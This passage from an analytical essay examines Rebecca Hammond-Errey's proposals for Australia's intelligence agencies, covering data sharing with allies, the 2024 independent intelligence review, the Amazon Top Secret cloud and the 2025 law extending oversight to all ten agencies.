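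Most people who buy chemicals in Australian shops are in Australia, and the privacy rules would presume them to be Australian, so the job would fall most naturally to ASIO or the police. ASIS and ASD could take part only if the work had a sufficient foreign connection or another agency properly asked for their help. Yet the 2021 change leaves a gap. If a company willingly sells or hands over its customer list, the agency that receives it has arguably not used a "covert and intrusive" method against those customers. The agency might therefore not need a minister's approval, even though the list could reveal more about an Australian than some intercepted messages would.

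Hammond-Errey's own standard makes the proposal harder to defend. She argues that secret capabilities, even legal ones, should stay within reasonable community expectations, because exceeding them could cause a backlash. Many Australians would probably expect the authorities to check who buys guns. They might feel differently about checks on who buys garden fertiliser or swimming-pool chemicals, and more so about a system that looked for signs of radicalisation in what people read or bought. The report doesn't show what these expectations are, because its interviews did not include the public.

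Hammond-Errey recommends that ONI lead two-way discussions with Australians about intelligence. These discussions would need to happen before an agency builds a system to have much influence on its design. Using public expectations as the test also has a weakness, because people who have grown used to companies tracking them may come to expect the government to do it too. The limit would then loosen without anyone deciding that it should.

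### What the agencies give in return

Companies and universities also need information from the agencies. Hammond-Errey argues that abundant data has created vulnerabilities in sectors that once had little to do with intelligence, including the technology industry, universities, the media and state governments. She says agencies should warn these organisations about threats such as espionage and cyber attacks, and ask them to help understand the threats and identify offenders. She writes that the idea of building relationships with the public "remains revelatory" for some people in the NIC.

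She proposes moving more staff between the agencies, think tanks, regulators and technology companies, and training agencies that have little experience of talking to outsiders. She also wants the agencies to argue publicly for more funding for the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, since much intelligence work abroad depends on its embassies and contacts. It is unusual to ask this of agencies that compete for public money themselves, but the request follows from her view that they should not grow at the diplomats' expense.

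A company has good reason to hesitate before telling an intelligence agency about its own security failures, because the information might reach a regulator or a court. The Intelligence Services Act, as it stood in January 2026, partly addresses this problem. It lets ASD pass on certain information about cyber security incidents only for permitted cyber security purposes, and it limits what recipients can do with it. This arrangement is more careful than the one Hammond-Errey outlines for purchase lists. It also protects the company that supplies the information, whereas handing over a purchase list mainly exposes the company's customers, who may never know that it was shared.

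### Sharing with allies

Hammond-Errey recommends closer exchange with the United States and Australia's other partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Her interviewees found it difficult to agree on data-sharing policy even within this group. She also wants the government to fund research into how to improve intelligence alliances, within the Five Eyes and with countries such as Japan and South Korea, because the public knows little about how they work.

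A further recommendation is to coordinate technical cooperation in the Five Eyes with that in AUKUS, the 2021 pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar 2 of AUKUS covers advanced technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Intelligence agencies lead technical cooperation in the Five Eyes, while defence departments lead it in AUKUS. Without coordination, the two groups could fund the same research twice or build systems that do not work together. Coordination is sensible but has a drawback for the countries outside AUKUS. If Australian and American engineers develop a translation tool under AUKUS rules, they may need separate permission to share it with Canada or New Zealand. Hammond-Errey acknowledges that cyber security and AI extend beyond defence and will need more thought.

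The report says much less about what allies collect on Australians. Suppose an American agency, rather than ASD, intercepts Elena's messages in Milan. To the Americans, she is a foreigner. ASD cannot avoid the approval rule by asking them to target her covertly, because the Act treats an express or implied request to a foreign partner like collection by ASD itself. In 2021, the government described this as a long-standing requirement that the new law would make explicit.

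The rule applies only to requests, though, so it doesn't cover messages that the Americans collect for their own reasons and then send to Australia. ASIS's rules were plainly written with such cases in mind, since they allow it to pass on information about Australians in a foreign agency's report to other Australian agencies that the minister has approved. Partners who have worked together for decades know what interests one another, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether one had implicitly requested the information or the other had volunteered it.

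ASD may also give a foreign partner intelligence about an Australian whom it did not deliberately target, provided the minister has approved the partner for this purpose. The minister must first be satisfied that there are arrangements to ensure the partner will follow ASD's privacy rules. The IGIS can inspect ASD's records to see what it sent, but has no comparable power to inspect an American database to see what happened to the intelligence afterwards.

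New partners would add to these difficulties. Hammond-Errey noted in 2023 that Japan had introduced rules for classifying secrets in 2014 but still lacked a hierarchy of classifications like those of its peers. She names South Korea only in the recommendation and gives no similar account of its rules. Under the law in force in January 2026, ASIS and ASD still need a minister's written approval for each foreign authority they cooperate with on intelligence. Australia could therefore begin by exchanging a narrow set of data, such as ship movements in the East China Sea, which would reveal little about individual Australians. Sharing large sets of travel or communications data would require much more confidence in how the partner protects them.

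The report also leaves out sovereignty in its more usual sense, a country's ability to act for itself. In her lecture, Hammond-Errey cites the American satellite companies Starlink and Viasat in the war in Ukraine as examples of how much power and vulnerability private technology can bring into a conflict. The report nevertheless recommends closer technical alignment with the United States and does not discuss which intelligence tasks Australia should still be able to perform alone. Shared systems make it quicker to exchange intelligence, but they could leave Australia with few alternatives if an American government restricted access or an American company withdrew a service.

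## How did reviewers and the Australian government respond?

*The Australian* covered the report on the day it came out. The United States Studies Centre's *Are our intelligence agencies too secretive?* (2023) is a notice of David Swan's interview with Hammond-Errey for the newspaper. Swan's headline continued, "A Sydney-based academic says it's problematic". The newspaper also ran an article by Hammond-Errey that day, which the USSC lists as "Security requires a balance of secrecy and transparency". The second title is closer to the report, which argues for both guarding the most important secrets and being more open. Neither piece is an independent assessment, because she was interviewed for one and wrote the other.

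### Praise and criticism of the book

The publisher's page for Hammond-Errey's book carries endorsements from three academics. Mark Phythian of the University of Leicester calls it a "path-breaking empirical analysis". Kira Vrist Rønn of the University of Southern Denmark praises its "substantial and exclusive access" to the agencies, and Christian Leuprecht of the Royal Military College of Canada praises its "innovative framework". Publishers select endorsements to help sell books, so the lack of criticism is unsurprising. The endorsements are decent evidence that the access was unusual, since other intelligence scholars are well placed to know that, but weaker evidence that the findings are important.

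Glenn Gerstell, general counsel of the US National Security Agency from 2015 to 2020, was less enthusiastic. In *BOOK REVIEW*, written for the American national security website the Cipher Brief, he calls the book thoughtful, comprehensive and highly useful for a university course, but adds, "There's nothing pathbreaking here." He thinks anyone who has followed the debates about AI and open-source information will find the topics familiar.

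He and Phythian could both be right. Hammond-Errey may well have been the first researcher to interview people in all ten agencies, and what they told her may have been what American and British specialists had been saying for years. Gerstell also thinks that most of her analysis applies readily to the United States and the United Kingdom. That somewhat supports her expectation that her themes hold in other democracies, though it is one practitioner's opinion.

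Gerstell's more serious complaint is that the book asserts a transformation without specifying where intelligence assessments will become more accurate or how analysis might get faster. Interviews could hardly have answered this, because someone would have to compare assessments made with and without the new data, and Riehle's work suggests that agencies have no dependable way to grade the results. But Gerstell also asks whether privacy law could severely reduce the value of commercial data, and whether limits on moving data across borders will cut off useful foreign information. These questions are fair criticism, because Hammond-Errey could have addressed both without interviewees.

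He also finds the details on AI "noticeably sparse", and guesses that the interviewees said little about it and that she didn't want to go beyond what they told her. The dates fit his guess, since the research ended in 2021.

### What the USSC asked for

In September 2023 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new independent review of the NIC. Hammond-Errey and her colleague Tom Barrett wrote the USSC's submission, which turned much of the report into requests and added two important ones. They asked for a single cloud provider, "preferably sovereign", and a survey every year or two of how much Australians know about and trust the agencies. ONI might lead the survey, and could publish the results or keep them inside the NIC.

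The survey would begin to provide evidence of what the public expects, which the report lacks. According to the USSC, nobody had yet done a comprehensive survey of Australians' trust in the agencies. But people can trust ASIO without knowing what it does, so the government would learn more by asking whether they accept a particular practice, such as matching chemical purchases against a list of suspects, than by asking about trust.

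The submission also called for a way for the public to raise concerns about an agency and get a quick answer, and for a unit to run digital pilot projects. It also called for an internal review of the future role of analysts, including whether an "analyst-free" model could suit some processes.

### What the 2024 review recommended

The reviewers, Heather Smith and Richard Maude, had both held senior posts at ONI's predecessor. They had full access to classified material and met ministers as well as agency heads. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published their 67 public recommendations in March 2025. The reviewers removed or amended some others for security reasons, so the classified version may contain a recommendation where the table records none.

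| Subject | The submission's request | The review's public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Finish the shared data environment proposed in 2017 | Agreed in substance: barriers remain, and agencies should catalogue their data |
| Cloud | One provider, preferably sovereign | Supported the cloud the government had already announced; relevant agencies should plan their move to it |
| Buildings | Shared classified buildings in major cities | Partly agreed: explore options outside Canberra |
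| AI | Train analysts and review their future role | Common principles and training for senior officials; no review of the analyst's role |
| Open-source intelligence | Combine it with secret intelligence | Agreed, with more investment |
| Public trust | A regular survey and a channel for concerns | No recommendation on either |
| Transparency | A central function to coordinate it | A policy on releasing intelligence; no central function |
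| Education | Teach parliamentarians about secrecy | Briefings for ministers and their staff |
| Technical advice | One board for agencies and overseers | A panel for overseers only |
| Partnerships | More movement of staff; research on alliances; coordination of the Five Eyes with AUKUS | A staff exchange with industry; no recommendation on the other two |

Smith and Maude write that intelligence agencies can protect the country only if the public is confident that somebody holds them to account. They recommend an annual evaluation, informed by a survey, of how well intelligence supports policy and decision-making. The government would learn each year whether its own officials were satisfied, but it would still have no measure of public confidence.

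The reviewers considered a separate agency for open-source intelligence but rejected the idea. They argue that each agency needs open sources for different purposes, and that a new body would duplicate the work of ONI's analysts, compete with them and cost money. They want the next independent review to reconsider the question.

Smith and Maude's findings about ONI are a problem for Hammond-Errey's recommendations, many of which rely on that office. ONI leads the other agencies but cannot set their budgets or make them cooperate, and Smith and Maude say cooperation is "too often relationship-dependent". They considered giving ONI more legal power but decided against it, because each agency answers to its own minister and nobody they consulted supported the change. They preferred more staff and a letter of expectations from the prime minister. So if an agency refuses to join a common data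 system, ONI can do little beyond trying to persuade it.

The reviewers support milder versions of the report's three claims. On secrecy, they say it is nearly impossible to operate today without leaving a digital footprint, which makes secret work harder and more expensive. The report makes the stronger claim that very little will stay secret forever. On nationality, the reviewers keep the distinction between Australians and others but accept that technology has made geography a poorer guide to which kind of intelligence an agency is handling. They also heard a compelling case for carrying out certain foreign intelligence activities inside Australia, and asked the government to review the rules for doing so.

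Smith and Maude add a barrier to sharing that has little to do with technology. Agencies write at Top Secret partly out of habit and partly because their systems allow it, while most of their readers work on systems at Secret or below. A summary without the most sensitive details would often reach more people than a new network would.

This agreement gives some support to Hammond-Errey's findings, because the reviewers saw classified evidence and spoke to the ministers who receive intelligence. But the reviewers also relied heavily on the agencies, whose staff were her main source.

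### AI and the search for unknown suspects

Smith and Maude's review found that agencies were already using AI, some more than others, mainly for translation and for drawing insights from large or complex data sets. The IGIS had made a preliminary inquiry in May 2024 and identified no legal, propriety or human rights concerns with how agencies were using it.

ASD and ASIO had already published principles for using AI, including lawful use and the primacy of human decisions. Not every agency had done the same, so the reviewers asked for one set of principles for the whole NIC and a consistent way of explaining AI to the public. They warned that human involvement may not be enough to correct a biased system. An analyst who checks only the twenty names a program ranks highest may never look at the person it wrongly ranked two-hundredth.

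The hardest legal question concerns what agencies call reference information, which includes names, addresses, vehicle details and similar records kept for general use. Smith and Maude say that agencies currently use it to answer basic questions quickly, and that this use needs no new statutory controls. But AI could let agencies search many data sets together for people they did not already suspect. One agency told the reviewers that the law was unclear about using AI to look for new leads across the data it holds.

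An agency that combines a woman's address, her car registration and some of her payments might learn that she parks near a cancer clinic every second Thursday. The reviewers call this a "mosaic effect". They want agencies to be able to use data in new ways, but they asked the Attorney-General's Department to consider what regulation this would require. They also recommended extending the agencies' privacy rules to reference information.

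The reviewers judged that Australia would also need policy work on commercially available information, like that already done in the United States. Hammond-Errey's proposal to match purchase lists against intelligence holdings would raise both issues. The reviewers discuss the law more specifically than she does.

Smith and Maude did not recommend an AI law specifically for the agencies, because they thought the agencies' use of AI had not changed enough since 2019 to justify one. They asked the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews security laws, to examine the question. They were also worried about rules that would discourage agencies from adopting AI. They consulted in 2023 and 2024, so their judgement about how little had changed is already old.

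### Did Hammond-Errey influence the review?

Smith and Maude cite Hammond-Errey's journal article once, for some of the characteristics of good intelligence it gives. They cite the USSC submission once, along with two others, on the government's duty to protect personal information if there is a data breach. They don't cite the report or the book, and she is not on their list of interviewees.

The resemblances between her requests and the reviewers' recommendations are weak evidence that she influenced them. The panel of technical advisers resembles the advisory board she requested, but Richardson had recommended a panel for the IGIS years earlier, and the IGIS preferred to hire its own adviser. Work on the Top Secret cloud had also begun before the USSC asked for one. According to Capital Brief's *The long and winding road to Amazon's $2 billion Top Secret cloud*, Amazon Web Services began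 negotiating with ASD in 2022, the year before both the report and the submission.

### The money and the American cloud

When it released the review, the government promised the Office of National Intelligence (ONI) A$44.6 million over four years from 2025–26, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes as support for "initial implementation". This is about A$11 million a year, or 0.25 per cent of the A$4.5 billion the NIC received in 2023. In ONI's *Release of the 2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (2025), its head, Andrew Shearer, singled out economic security, crisis warning and open-source intelligence. Only open-source intelligence is a main concern of the report.

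The government made a far larger commitment in July 2024, when it announced that Amazon would build a TOP SECRET Cloud for the intelligence agencies and the Defence department. Albanese and Marles put the cost at A$2 billion or more over ten years in *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. Rachel Noble, then head of ASD, said the agency would use more AI to analyse data as part of the move, according to Reuters' *Australia spy agency moves intelligence data to cloud in Amazon deal* (2024).

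The Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* promises rapid sharing among all ten agencies. The cloud addresses the interviewees' complaint about disks and printed pages better than anything else the government has done. But it is a Top Secret system, so in the Brisbane example somebody would still have to move AUSTRAC's payment record up from Protected, or move a safe version of ASD's intercept down to that level.

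Albanese and Marles call the cloud sovereign. The data centres will be in Australia, but the USSC had asked for a sovereign provider, and Amazon remains subject to American law wherever its machines are. How much this matters depends on details the two ministers did not give. If ASD alone holds the encryption keys, an American court could order Amazon to hand over the data but would get nothing readable. Holding the keys would not help if Amazon stopped maintaining the system. Australia would then need staff who could run it or somewhere else to put the data.

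The government had practical reasons to choose Amazon. The company has similar contracts with the United States and the United Kingdom, and the ministers wanted a system that would work easily with American ones. The government may also have had few willing companies to choose from, since Capital Brief reports that Microsoft withdrew in 2022 from building high-security data centres for ONI after about eighteen months of talks. Brookes, in *Australia's Top Secret cloud and the battle for sovereignty*, notes that the government passed over local providers while praising sovereignty. He gave 2027 as the launch date and reported that experts already doubted that date, partly because Australia might not have enough security-cleared people to build and run the cloud.

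### Oversight of all ten agencies

Hammond-Errey had asked for stronger oversight, particularly of the four newer agencies. In June 2023, the government introduced a bill to extend oversight, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was dissolved (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 15, 2025-26*). A new version passed on 27 November 2025 and became law on 4 December (Parliament of Australia, *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025*, 2025).

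The Act extends oversight by the IGIS and the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security to all ten agencies. This oversight covers everything the ACIC does, but only the "intelligence functions" of AUSTRAC, the AFP and Home Affairs, according to the committee's *PJCIS Media Release* (2025). The committee can now ask the IGIS to inquire into certain operations, and both the IGIS and ONI must brief it every year. The Act also exempts defence officials and others from liability for some computer-related conduct.

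In *Albanese Government delivers legislation to strengthen oversight of the National Intelligence Community*, Attorney-General Rowland calls the legislation the most significant reform of intelligence oversight in decades. It closes a gap in the oversight of shared data. The IGIS could already inspect what ASD did with a payment record from AUSTRAC, and can now also examine how AUSTRAC's intelligence staff chose that record and why they passed it on.

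Richardson had opposed including the AFP and Home Affairs because he saw no gap in their oversight and thought their intelligence work differed from that of the other agencies. Police work is difficult to divide between overseers because a detective may use the same phone records to understand a drug network and to prosecute one of its members. The first use looks like intelligence, which the IGIS oversees, while the second is law enforcement, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman oversees. Smith and Maude thought the two offices could manage this by cooperating. They also noted that the Ombudsman can generally check only whether police used their covert powers legally, while the IGIS can also consider whether an action was proper, and they recommended giving the Ombudsman that wider power.
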